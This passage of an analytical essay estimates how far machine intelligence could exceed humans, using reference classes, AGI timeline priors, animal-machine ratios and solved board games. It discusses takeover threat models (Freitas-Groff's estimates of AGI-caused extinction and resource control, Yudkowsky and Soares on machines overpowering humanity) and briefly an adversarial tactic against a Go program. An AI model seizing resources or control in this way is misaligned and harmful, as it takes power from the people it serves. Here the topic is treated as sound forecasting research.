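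Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, besides thinking faster, machines could work without sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. The supplement counts improvements in the quality of thought as a further gain. They also argue that a strong advantage on just one or two dimensions may be decisive, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had roughly the same brains as the people they conquered. If so, the difference between a ceiling of 3 and 3,000 times human level may not matter for whether machines could overpower humanity, though it could matter a great deal for estimates of economic growth or the pace of science.

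Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start instead from the first ASARA systems, meaning AI that can do all the work of AI research and development, and ask how much further software could improve. They accept that there must be some limit, if only because fixed hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms. But they see no good reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above the first ASARA systems.

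Part of their case repeats the coincidence argument. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough for science and engineering, and there is no reason the first should also be the best possible. They add that people still benefit from growing populations, specialisation and cultural change, with no apparent fundamental limit. This is good evidence that *groups* of people haven't reached a ceiling, but weaker evidence about a single mind, since a larger population can produce more science even if nobody in it gets cleverer.

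The argument from training is the most useful for estimating the distance to the limit. ASARA systems will probably need orders of magnitude more computation for their training than a human brain performs on the way to adulthood. If a machine needs 1,000 times as much as a brain to reach the same level, then a thousandfold improvement in training efficiency must be possible, because brains already achieve that efficiency. This gives a numerical lower bound on the distance without assuming anything about coincidences. However, the comparison leaves out the very long evolutionary process that produced the wiring a baby's brain starts with. The thousandfold improvement would also only match the brain's efficiency, so the distance from there to the limit is still unknown.

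### The width of the human range

Eth and Davidson also mention that people differ widely in their cognitive abilities. AI forecasters have long disagreed about whether these differences are large compared with the differences between species. Yudkowsky has long argued that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial beside the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is large compared with the space below it. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

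Whether the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human depends partly on whether we compare ratios or differences. Slate Star Codex's 2017 essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* uses encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size adjusted for body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2). The essay's author doesn't know which comparison to use.

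Even a definite answer about whether humans are near the limit wouldn't tell us where the limit is. AI Impacts says its page doesn't address how far above humans intelligence could reach, but it does explain why the variation among people is a poor guide to how hard it would be to improve on them. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, and selection removes them only gradually, so some people will always do worse than others, no matter how close the best are to a limit. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't tell us whether a better machine is possible.

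The spread of ability among existing people can still serve as a unit for measuring higher intelligence. According to Slate Star Codex, the physicist Stephen Hsu estimated that genetic engineering taken to its logical conclusion could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. The figure of one hundred rests on assumptions about how the effects of many genes would combine, and it could not have come from a survey of human ability, however wide the spread.

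## Species and earlier technologies as reference classes

A forecaster can count past cases instead of arguing about coincidences. The natural reference class for the upper limit of machine intelligence has no members, but people have counted cases for two related questions: how much superhuman AI might take from humanity, and when AI will match people at nearly all mental work. Neither event has a precedent, so these attempts give some idea of how useful counting is when the right class is empty.

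### What newly dominant species took

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for what superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do to us. He estimated the probability that it causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control. Neither quantity is an upper limit on machine intelligence, because an AI could control every farm and factory on Earth and still be far below that limit, while a maximally intelligent AI might control nothing if its owners restricted it.

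He uses six classes: newly intelligent species, known extinction threats such as asteroids, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, AI systems so far, and faulty products. He gives the most weight to the species class, then to the known threats, and far less to the others. Within each class, he starts with equal weights, reduces the weight of near-duplicates, and sometimes favours a measure he finds especially convincing.

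Humans are the most informative case in the species class. About half of all megafauna species died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, after people arrived. But he knows of no other clever species that has caused widespread extinction, so he enters the human figure three times, first as 50%, then as 6.25% (divided by the 8 living species of great ape), and then as 0.11% (divided by the 450 species of primate). The two smaller figures are estimates of the share of species that a randomly chosen great ape or primate species would drive extinct. Mammals that people introduced to islands supply a few more cases.

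He measures resources by quantities such as land and biomass. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their domesticated species make up only 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all biomass. He divides these figures in the same way, which brings the share of all biomass below one part in a million.

He also has to decide how fast an AI would act. If its influence grows on a biological timescale, he assumes that the human case implies no effect within fifty years. If influence depends instead on the amount of computation performed, an AI could match all of human history in that time. He weights the two possibilities equally, so his fifty-year figures for resources are half his eventual ones.

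| Fifty-year estimate from the species class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Share of resources controlled | $7.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |

For resources, the arithmetic mean of the entries is about 425 times their geometric mean. For extinction, it is 13 times.

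The choice of mean also affects Freitas-Groff's headline results. Across all the classes, he puts the mean probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 at 0.03% using the geometric mean and 4% using the arithmetic mean, so the range between them doesn't represent uncertainty about the evidence.

### Why the two means differ

The geometric mean of $n$ equally weighted values is the $n$th root of their product. For example, estimates of 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of about 5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%. If the lower estimate drops to 0.00001%, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.01%. This is because the arithmetic mean of widely spread values depends almost entirely on the largest ones, while the geometric mean halves whenever the product falls by a factor of $2^n$, no matter which values shrink.

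If the natural logarithms of the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of

$$e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

For $\sigma = 1$ this factor is only 1.6. A factor of 425 requires a $\sigma$ of about 3.5, or one and a half orders of magnitude, and guesses about machine intelligence can easily differ by that much.

Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds, $p/(1-p)$, rather than to probabilities. This makes no practical difference when the probabilities are small, but it lets values near 100% raise the result as strongly as values near zero lower it. His figures for the eventual share of resources held by governments and corporations range from 9% to 99.9%. Their arithmetic mean is 40%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 59%, because 99.9% is equivalent to odds of 999 to 1.

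A zero anywhere in the list makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with the next lowest value. This choice matters, because replacing a zero with one in a thousand gives a very different result from replacing it with one in a billion. He describes the exercise as rough, and the tables contain at least one error. For the share of the economy that AI might hold after fifty years, he reports values from 34.3% to 69.3% but an arithmetic mean of 30.5%, which is impossible because no weighted average can be lower than the smallest value.

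Each mean has a justification. The arithmetic mean is right when the entries are competing hypotheses about the case at hand, each with some probability of being correct. If there is a 10% chance that AGI will resemble humans, who took half the land, and a 90% chance that it will resemble the other apes, who took almost none, its expected share of the land is about 5%.

The geometric mean suits repeated estimates of one quantity when a guess ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. It also lets us pool experts' odds before or after they see new evidence and get the same result. If several experts give odds on an event and then all see evidence that is three times as probable if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, each expert triples their odds, so the geometric mean of the odds triples too. With an arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order matters. The geometric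 mean also gives the same result for multiples and for fractions, so the two tasks whose ceilings averaged either 51 or 3.9 times human level, depending on which we used, have a geometric mean of 14 both ways.

The arithmetic mean suits the species data better, because the entries are different analogies for AGI, not repeated measurements of one thing. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small entries. Giving 10% of the weight to a new species with a resource share of $10^{-15}$, such as a rare beetle, would cut the geometric mean by a factor of 13 but lower the arithmetic mean only from 6.0% to 5.4%. However, the arithmetic mean mostly reflects how much weight Freitas-Groff gives to the undivided human figures. Someone who is sure that humans are the right comparison should use those figures alone and ignore the apes, while someone who thinks humans were a fluke should expect a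 share close to zero.

He accepts much of this. Critics of reference classes complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his results, the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more reason they have to worry about AI.

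### Laplace's rule and the date of AGI

Freitas-Groff also uses earlier inventions as a reference class. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero and, as he points out, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. He uses a standard prior that puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 1. After $n$ threatening inventions without an extinction, the probability that the next one causes extinction is $0.5/(n+1)$ under this prior, or 0.6% if $n$ is 80. A prior that spreads its weight evenly between 0 and 1 gives $1/(n+2)$, or 1.2%.

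That second formula is a case of Laplace's *rule of succession*. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the rule puts the probability that the next trial succeeds at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace used the rule of succession to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applies the rule to the date of AGI. It defines AGI as a program, or a set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. Each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of AI research, counts as a trial, and building AGI counts as a success. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule put the chance of AGI at 1/66 for 2021 and at 20% for the period from the start of 2021 to the end of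 2036.

The same rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Highly ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials the chance of success within ten years is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%. This is the cube factory problem again, since the rule gives the first trial an even chance whatever its length.

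After $n$ failures, Laplace's rule puts the probability of at least $m$ more failures at $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, which is one half when $m$ is $n+1$. The median wait is therefore about as long as the wait so far, which is close to Lindy's rule, while the mean wait is infinite. In the shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson compares this reasoning to guessing that a month-old building will stand for another month. We know that buildings usually last for many years, but Laplace's rule ignores this.

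His remedy is to replace the 2 in the denominator with a number $m$ that reflects how hard the task looked at the start. After $N$ failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{N+m},$$

so the first trial has a probability of $1/m$. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 then works out at $16/(79+m)$.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within the first ten years | Chance by 2036, after failure up to 2020 |
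|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1.5% |

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose $m$. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. For example, physicists learned of the strong nuclear force after 1930 and had built an atom bomb by 1945. He admits that his list of such successes suffers from selection bias. He concludes from this class that the chance of developing AGI in the first 50 years of effort should be between 5% and 50%, so the first-year chance should be between 1/1,000 and 1/50.

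He uses technologies that transformed work and society to set an upper bound on the annual probability of AGI. He counts two such transformations, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years suggests an annual probability of about 1/5,000. But he assumes that a transformation is more likely in years with more technological progress, which raises the estimate for 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40. In effect, he has changed the unit from a year to an amount of progress, and this multiplies the estimate by 38 to 125 without any new cases. He settles on an upper bound of 1/100.

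The remaining classes are other exciting technologies now under development and notable mathematical conjectures. The conjectures suggest a 6% chance of AGI by 2036, but he gives them the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He prefers a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

He then adjusts for the growth of the field. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, but AI grew by 11% according to his preferred source, so he counts each calendar year as nearly three trials. This raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting trials by growth in computation raises it to 15%. After combining these approaches and giving some weight to the chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. He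 deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems were in 2020 and how fast they were improving.

The years of failure also change how much weight each version of the rule deserves. Imagine a forecaster who in 1956 gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the 64 straight failures that followed had only a 1 in 65 chance of happening. By the end of 2020, her probability that AGI is impossible has risen to 94%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 is about 1%. If she had paired the same 20% with a version of the rule that starts with a first-year chance of 1/100, the figures would be 29% and 6%. The lower starting chance would have left her with a higher estimate for 2036 because the failures would have counted less against the rule.

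### What the reviewers objected

Davidson published the report with responses from academic reviewers. One of them called it the most serious attempt he had seen at estimating when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He disliked using a single probability distribution because it leaves out how confident the forecaster is in it. He preferred a set of weighted priors, with a decision rule that uses the disagreement between the priors.

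In his response, Davidson gave an example in which investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted priors imply that AGI is far away, and the fifth implies that it is near. The expected payoff from investing is 0.6, so a person who maximises expected payoff doesn't invest. The reviewer's rule is based on regret, the difference between what a person gets and the most they could have got. The worst regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so with equal weights a person following the rule invests. Merging the five priors into one would lose the information needed to apply this rule.

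The same reviewer thought the report paid too little attention to change over time, and that if AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, the chance of success should be recalculated after each. Davidson had tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the results were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. They were this close because the models made no assumption about how many steps remained in 2020, which could have been just one. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but someone who knew how many steps remained would have good reason to use neither model.

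In his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions clearly in the abstract and introduction, with papers that scatter them throughout the text. Davidson's report sets out its main inputs near the start, but the reasons for them take up much of a very long document. A critic quoted on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum explanation of the method, makes the more basic objection that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson can partly avoid this by starting from a judgement about the first 50 years and working back to the first year, but someone still has to make that judgement.

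### What carries over to a ceiling

Davidson's solution to the problem of trial length also works for ceilings. He fixes a judgement about the world, such as a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years, and then finds the first-trial probability that matches it, whether a trial lasts a month or a year. Someone estimating a ceiling could likewise start with a 10% chance that machines can never exceed twice human speed and a 10% chance that they can exceed a million times human speed. Because these are quantiles, they would still hold if the ceiling were expressed as time taken instead of speed. For a ceiling, it would also be sensible to use one reference class for a lower bound and another for an upper bound, instead of averaging all the classes.

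Each year without AGI is evidence against the more optimistic priors for its arrival date, but no year will ever provide such direct evidence against a forecast that puts the upper limit of machine intelligence a million times too high.

Freitas-Groff's shares can't exceed 100%, which limits how far one extreme entry can raise their arithmetic mean, but multiples of human ability have no such cap, so their arithmetic mean can be almost any size.

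### Machines against animals

Animals and machines share some abilities. If machines typically beat the best animal by some factor, that factor might be a starting estimate for how far they could surpass humans at thinking. The table below compares animals and machines on seven abilities.

| Ability | Machine | Animal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | SR-71 jet, 1976: 3,530 km/h | Common swift: 112 km/h | 32 |
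| Speed on land | ThrustSSC jet car, 1997: 1,228 km/h | Cheetah: 104 km/h | 12 |
| Height of a standing jump | Spring-powered jumper, 2022: 33 m | Bushbaby: 2.25 m | 15 |
| Distance flown without refuelling or feeding | GlobalFlyer aircraft, 2006: 41,467 km | Bar-tailed godwit, 2022: 13,560 km | 3.1 |
| Distance glided per metre of height lost | Best sailplanes: about 70 m | Albatross: about 22 m | 3.2 |
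| Time aloft on wings | Zephyr solar drone, 2025: 67 days | Common swift: about 300 days | 0.22 |
| Arithmetic operations per second | El Capitan supercomputer, 2024: $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ | Person: about 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ |

The gliding row measures the energy efficiency of flight, since a glider that loses less height uses less energy to cover the same distance. Almost every row depends on a debatable choice of what counts as equivalent. For speed, the X-15 rocket plane flew about twice as fast as the SR-71, and some bats may fly faster than swifts. Swifts still lead in time aloft because they eat and sleep on the wing, but nature loses that lead if balloons count, since one of Google's Loon balloons stayed up for 312 days.

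The seven ratios have a mean of $2.4 \times 10^{17}$, a geometric mean of about 1,500 and a median of 12. Removing the arithmetic row lowers the mean by more than sixteen orders of magnitude, to 11. The geometric mean falls to 4.8 and the median to 7.5.

An extreme case at the other end does the opposite. A gut bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and carries roughly a megabyte of genetic information. A two-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so gram for gram it holds about 7 millionths as much. (A gram of bacteria contains mostly copies of the same megabyte, so some people would reject the comparison.)

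| Class | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven abilities | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 12 | 1,500 |
| Without arithmetic | 11 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| All seven plus storage density | $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ | 7.5 | 140 |
| Storage density in place of arithmetic | 9.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The geometric mean suggests that machines either outperform nature by a factor of 1,500 or fall short of it, depending on which extreme case we include. Including self-copying would make the mean zero, because no machine can copy itself from raw materials, while a bacterium can copy itself from simple nutrients in about twenty minutes.

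The median stays between 3.2 and 12, but it is less trustworthy than this makes it look, because four of the seven abilities are kinds of flight. Someone more interested in computers might include one kind of flight and four kinds of calculation, such as adding, multiplying, sorting and searching. The median would then be the figure for one of the calculations, which would be at least in the billions. Using the median limits the effect of a few strange entries, but it doesn't correct for a list drawn mostly from one kind of ability.

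All the machine figures are records or other achievements to date, so the ratios are lower bounds on ceilings. The mean, median and geometric mean can't fall when an entry rises, so each is also a lower bound on the same summary of the ceilings. A ratio below 1 is a particularly weak bound. For example, the drone's 67-day flight gives us no reason to think that an aircraft couldn't stay up for ten years.

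These ratios depend on the constraints we set, as the definition of a ceiling did. El Capitan draws about 30 million watts and a brain about 20, so counting operations per watt reduces the arithmetic ratio to around $10^{12}$. That is still enormous, probably because selection never favoured people for rapid multiplication, whereas it has been improving flight in birds for some 150 million years. This suggests sorting abilities by how long and how strongly selection acted on them before taking any average. Face recognition would then be grouped with flight, and long division with rapid multiplication. Scientific research is harder to place, because it draws on old abilities such as planning and on very recent ones such as algebra.

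## Board games, where best play is sometimes known

Records set by jets, jumpers and supercomputers give only lower bounds on the upper limit. In some board games we know the limit, because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a large enough calculation can show the best result each side can force. Machines have overtaken the best people at most of these games, so we can compare the best human, the best machine and the best possible play.

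### Noughts and crosses, draughts and Othello

Most adults can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses. If both sides play perfectly, the game is a draw, so nobody can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. Hutter could therefore use the game as an example of a world where intelligence has an upper bound. But a player who never loses may still miss a win when an opponent makes a mistake. Researchers therefore distinguish a *weak solution*, which gives the result of best play and a way to achieve it from the start, from a *strong solution*, which does the same for every position that can arise, including those that follow mistakes.

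Draughts, or checkers, has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced a weak solution of the game, which is a draw with perfect play. They had started in 1989 and worked from both ends of the game. For the endgame, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening until every line that mattered reached a position in the database.

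The forward search is feasible because we can skip most moves in a proof. To show that White can hold a draw, we must consider every move Black might make but only one good reply to each. If each turn offers $b$ moves and the game lasts $d$ turns, this reduces the search from about $b^d$ positions to $b^{d/2}$ at best. For draughts, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that this would still leave about $10^{21}$ positions without the database, more than a lifetime's computing. With the database, the forward search needed about $10^{14}$ positions. Tournament players begin from one of roughly 300 three-move openings, and the researchers had to solve only 19 of them for the proof.

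The best human checkers player, Marion Tinsley, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. His opponents were people, who may have missed chances to beat him, so his 1992 match against Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's group had built, is better evidence of how close he came to perfect play. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. Chinook was still imperfect then, so the match can't show how often he would have lost to a perfect player, but it suggests that he could usually have drawn.

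Experts had suspected for decades that draughts was a draw, but they were less reliable about particular positions. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes one that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until the program Chinook refuted this view in less than a second.

Othello, in which players flip each other's discs, has around $10^{28}$ positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims a weak solution in which perfect play again leads to a draw. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares empty, counting mirror images once, and predicted the result of each. He then picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. He confirmed all 2,587 predictions by solving about 1.5 billion later positions with a modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program.

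Takizawa says the result only just qualifies as a weak solution, because some positions still take a lot of computing during play. He also says his program may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder. In November 2023, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2023) noted that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified the work. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), John Kominek worried that the changes to Edax might make it overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it, explaining that the change affects speed.

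That is a useful check on one part of the calculation, but it doesn't repeat the whole. The code and data are public, so others can attempt a full rerun. Takizawa's later paper, *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024), describes certificates that outsiders could use to verify such solutions, but applies its methods to Othello on a smaller 6×6 board. With best play, Othello on the full board is probably a draw, as experts had expected, but this claim has had less scrutiny than the draughts proof.

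People are far from perfect play at Othello. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none. Programs have an enormous advantage near the end of a game. According to *OLIVAW* (2021), they play the last 20 to 30 moves perfectly by searching every possibility.

### What a chess rating can measure

Nobody has solved chess, which has somewhere between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ positions. *Evaluating Engines Endgame* (2024), a talk on programs descended from DeepMind's AlphaZero, describes complete databases for positions with seven or fewer pieces and evidence that such programs still make mistakes. For the full game, any estimate of the ceiling has to come from results between imperfect players, which chess players summarise with *Elo ratings*.

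The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

After each game, a player's Elo rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 91%. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change them.

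The world chess champion, Dommaraju Gukesh, was rated 2710 in November 2026 (Mint, *D Gukesh's road to World Chess Championship 2026*, 2026), only 26th in the world (Business Standard, *Gukesh vs Sindarov World Chess Championship 2026*, 2026). Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, was rated 2840 in May (*Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700*, 2026). The engine Stockfish 18, running on one processor, was rated 3612 in February (Schüle, *CEGT*, 2026).

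At face value, the 902-point gap means that Gukesh would score about 0.55% against Stockfish, or one draw in every 90 games and no wins. But engines are rated on games against other engines, and people on games against other people, so nothing keeps the two scales aligned. Ratings differ even between engine lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on a list for chess with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 on another list with a different set of starts. The ratings differ because each list has its own opponents, starting positions and zero point.

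It is safer to ask how far a perfect player would be above the best engine on the same list. Draws limit the answer. Suppose that a perfect player never loses to Stockfish, wins a share $w$ of the games and draws the rest. Its score is $(1+w)/2$, and its lead is

$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{1+w}{1-w}.$$

If a perfect player beat Stockfish in 10% of their games and drew the rest, it would score 55%, and its rating would be only 35 points higher. Winning a quarter would put it 89 points ahead, and winning half would put it 191 ahead. A perfect player could therefore find a better move than Stockfish in almost every game and still gain very few points, if most of Stockfish's errors weren't serious enough to turn a draw into a loss.

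Top chess engines draw most of their games against each other. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder ran 27,000 games between Stockfish 18 and other strong engines, and 62% were draws. Against Reckless, one of its closest rivals, Stockfish won 579 games, lost 307 and drew 2,114, a draw rate of 70%. This gave it a score of 54.5% and a lead of about 32 rating points. Its lead over Stockfish 15, released in 2022, was 92 points.

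The draw rate depends on how the games begin. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) records that White won 31.5% of games and Black 6.6% in an earlier run of 27,000 games. This gap suggests that the openings favoured White. Testers often choose such openings because the best engines would otherwise draw nearly every game. The openings also limit how well a perfect player can do. It might gain almost nothing on Stockfish from perfectly balanced positions, and even a perfect player can lose as Black if the opening is already lost for Black.

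Perfect play can still leave a choice of moves. Several moves may all preserve a draw, but some make it much easier for an opponent to go wrong. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) illustrates this with a game that is also a draw under best play. The paper sorts draws into subclasses, and its program steers towards those that are hard to hold. When the program aimed for one such ending in the standard game, its opponent almost always made a losing mistake on the way. A program that picked drawing moves at random would be just as perfect in theory but would earn a lower rating. A program that never lost could even rank below one that made mistakes but was better at beating weak opponents.

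The computer scientist Kenneth Regan published an estimate of the rating of perfect play in chess. He measured how much human players at each level lose per move compared with an engine's preferred move. The average loss falls as ratings rise, and extending the trend to zero loss gives about 3,600 on the human scale. This extrapolates roughly 800 points beyond the best humans, and zero loss means only agreement with the engine he used. Stockfish's rating of 3612 can't be used to test the estimate, because its scale isn't connected to the human one.

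Another approach is to look for ratings levelling off. The hobbyist list of SCCT (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Stockfish 17 at 3800, with a margin of error of 5 and a draw rate of 73%. The newer engine may have little room to improve, or the test may produce too many draws to show the improvement. Either would keep ratings from rising much further under those conditions, but only the first would mean that the engine's moves were close to perfect.

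### Handicap stones in Go

Go has a more direct measure of the distance between players, which is the number of extra stones the weaker player must place on the board before the game starts to make it even. Before 2016, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player, but they had never faced anyone much better than themselves.

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one at Go without a handicap. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then widely considered the world's best player, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a two-stone advantage. In December 2019 Lee played two games with the same advantage against the Korean program HanDol and won one.

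Losing to Fine Art with a two-stone handicap suggests that the ceiling is more than two stones above the player, since a perfect player should do at least as well as Fine Art. But one game is a small sample, and the player may have had a bad day. The results fit the old estimate of three or four stones, and would also fit six. A program that gives professionals two stones provides a lower bound on their distance from perfect play, but little evidence about an upper bound.

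A program can be far ahead of professionals and still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that would have beaten any professional in normal play. He surrounded its stones in a way that it failed to detect, using a tactic that researchers' software had discovered. *Analysing KataGo* (2025) instead compares a program with perfect play, by testing whether KataGo, a strong open-source program, can find exact solutions. Such tests can reveal errors that no human opponent would exploit, although the positions that researchers can solve exactly are much simpler than a full game.

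### Five games without a common unit

| Game | Best human | Best machine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Never loses | Never loses | Draw (known) |
| Draughts | Tinsley: three losses in 1950–1991 | Never loses, since 2007 | Draw (known) |
| Othello | World champion lost 0–6 to a program in 1997 | Never loses, if the 2023 claim is right | Draw (claimed) |
| Chess | Carlsen: 2840; world champion: 2710 | Stockfish 18: 3612 on a separate scale | Unknown; 35 points above Stockfish if perfect play scores 55% against it |
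| Go | Ke Jie lost with a two-stone handicap | At least two stones above Ke, on that one result | Unknown; professionals guessed three or four stones above themselves |

The last column can't be meaningfully averaged, because it mixes game results, rating points and stones. Converting stones into rating points doesn't solve the problem, because the conversion rate changes with skill. An extra stone is worth more rating points between strong players, who rarely waste the advantage, than between beginners, who may waste it several times in one game. The rate is least certain near perfect play, where we would need it.

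Even if we measured the gaps in a common unit, their average would depend on the choice of scale, as it did with fractions and multiples earlier. Suppose we take the human scores at face value, and the gap between the best human and perfect play is 0 rating points in noughts and crosses and 807 in chess (Carlsen's distance from Stockfish plus 35). The average gap is then about 400 points, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the perfect player if we treat expected scores as chances. If we average the odds instead, 1 to 1 and 104 to 1, we get about 53 to 1, or 690 points.

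Ranking the games by the gap between the best people and perfect play takes fewer assumptions than measuring each gap. In noughts and crosses the best people play perfectly, and in draughts they were close enough to draw most games against a strong program. In Othello, chess and Go, the best people now lose to machines almost every time. It is hard to tell which of these three games has the largest gap, but the median of the five is one of them however we order them. The median game therefore suggests that the best people are clearly below the ceiling, but it doesn't tell us how far below.

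Even this modest result depends on which games are listed. Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps, has a perfect strategy that a person can work out with pencil and paper. Noughts and crosses on a 4×4 board is an easy draw. Adding these two makes draughts the median of the seven games, and the typical champion then appears close to perfect.

### How games get into the class

A list of popular games leaves out many cases in which humans reached the ceiling, which makes the typical gap between human play and best play look larger than it would be across all games. People keep playing games that remain difficult, and they give up or alter the ones they have mastered. Few people would list Nim among the great games, and adults mostly stop playing noughts and crosses. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that draughts tournaments choose the first three moves at random because players find the standard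 start boring. Engine testers similarly use unbalanced openings to avoid endless draws.

Choosing board games as evidence also favours machines, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately, which it can't do with surgery or diplomacy. Best play is known for even fewer games, because researchers can solve only those that are small or simple enough. The games solved before draughts had relatively few positions (nine men's morris has about $10^{11}$), fairly easy move decisions, or both. If simpler games are also easier for people to play well, a list of only solved games would make humans look closer to perfect than they usually are.

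These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Choosing rules at random might give a fairer sample, but most random games would be trivial or unplayable, and no one would have trained for years to play them. Human skill depends on practice, so comparing champions with machines only makes sense for games people care about.

The case for extending the class to other work is that effort was a poor predictor of closeness to the ceiling. Chess, Go and Othello have had professionals or championships, large literatures and players who started as children. Competition punished mistakes quickly and publicly. Yet the best human players were far below what machines could do. Scientists and managers often get slower and less accurate feedback, so decades of experience in their fields are weak evidence that they are near a limit. The 97-year error in draughts is a small example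 of how long experts can agree on something false, even in a game whose rules fit on a page.

The case against basing the prior on board games is that games have a fixed goal. A player can do no better than win every game that the opponent lets them win. Designing a drug or writing a novel has no obvious maximum, because a better result may always be possible and people may disagree about what counts as better. Chance limits performance at other tasks, such as predicting a coin toss, but it doesn't limit the best strategy in a perfect-information game. A machine's superiority at the measurable part of a job, such as recalling precedents, might also make little difference to the outcome because something else limits the outcome.

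Formal mathematics is only partly like a board game. A computer can check every step of a proof as strictly as it checks a move in chess, so a machine can practise with reliable feedback. But mathematicians also choose which theorems are worth proving, and those choices have no final score. The evidence from games therefore applies better to finding a proof of a stated theorem than to deciding what to prove. Even for finding proofs, it is mainly a reason to doubt that humans are near the limit, because the games provide no common unit for measuring the distance to it.

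## Forecasting and persuasion, where humans were thought to be near the limit

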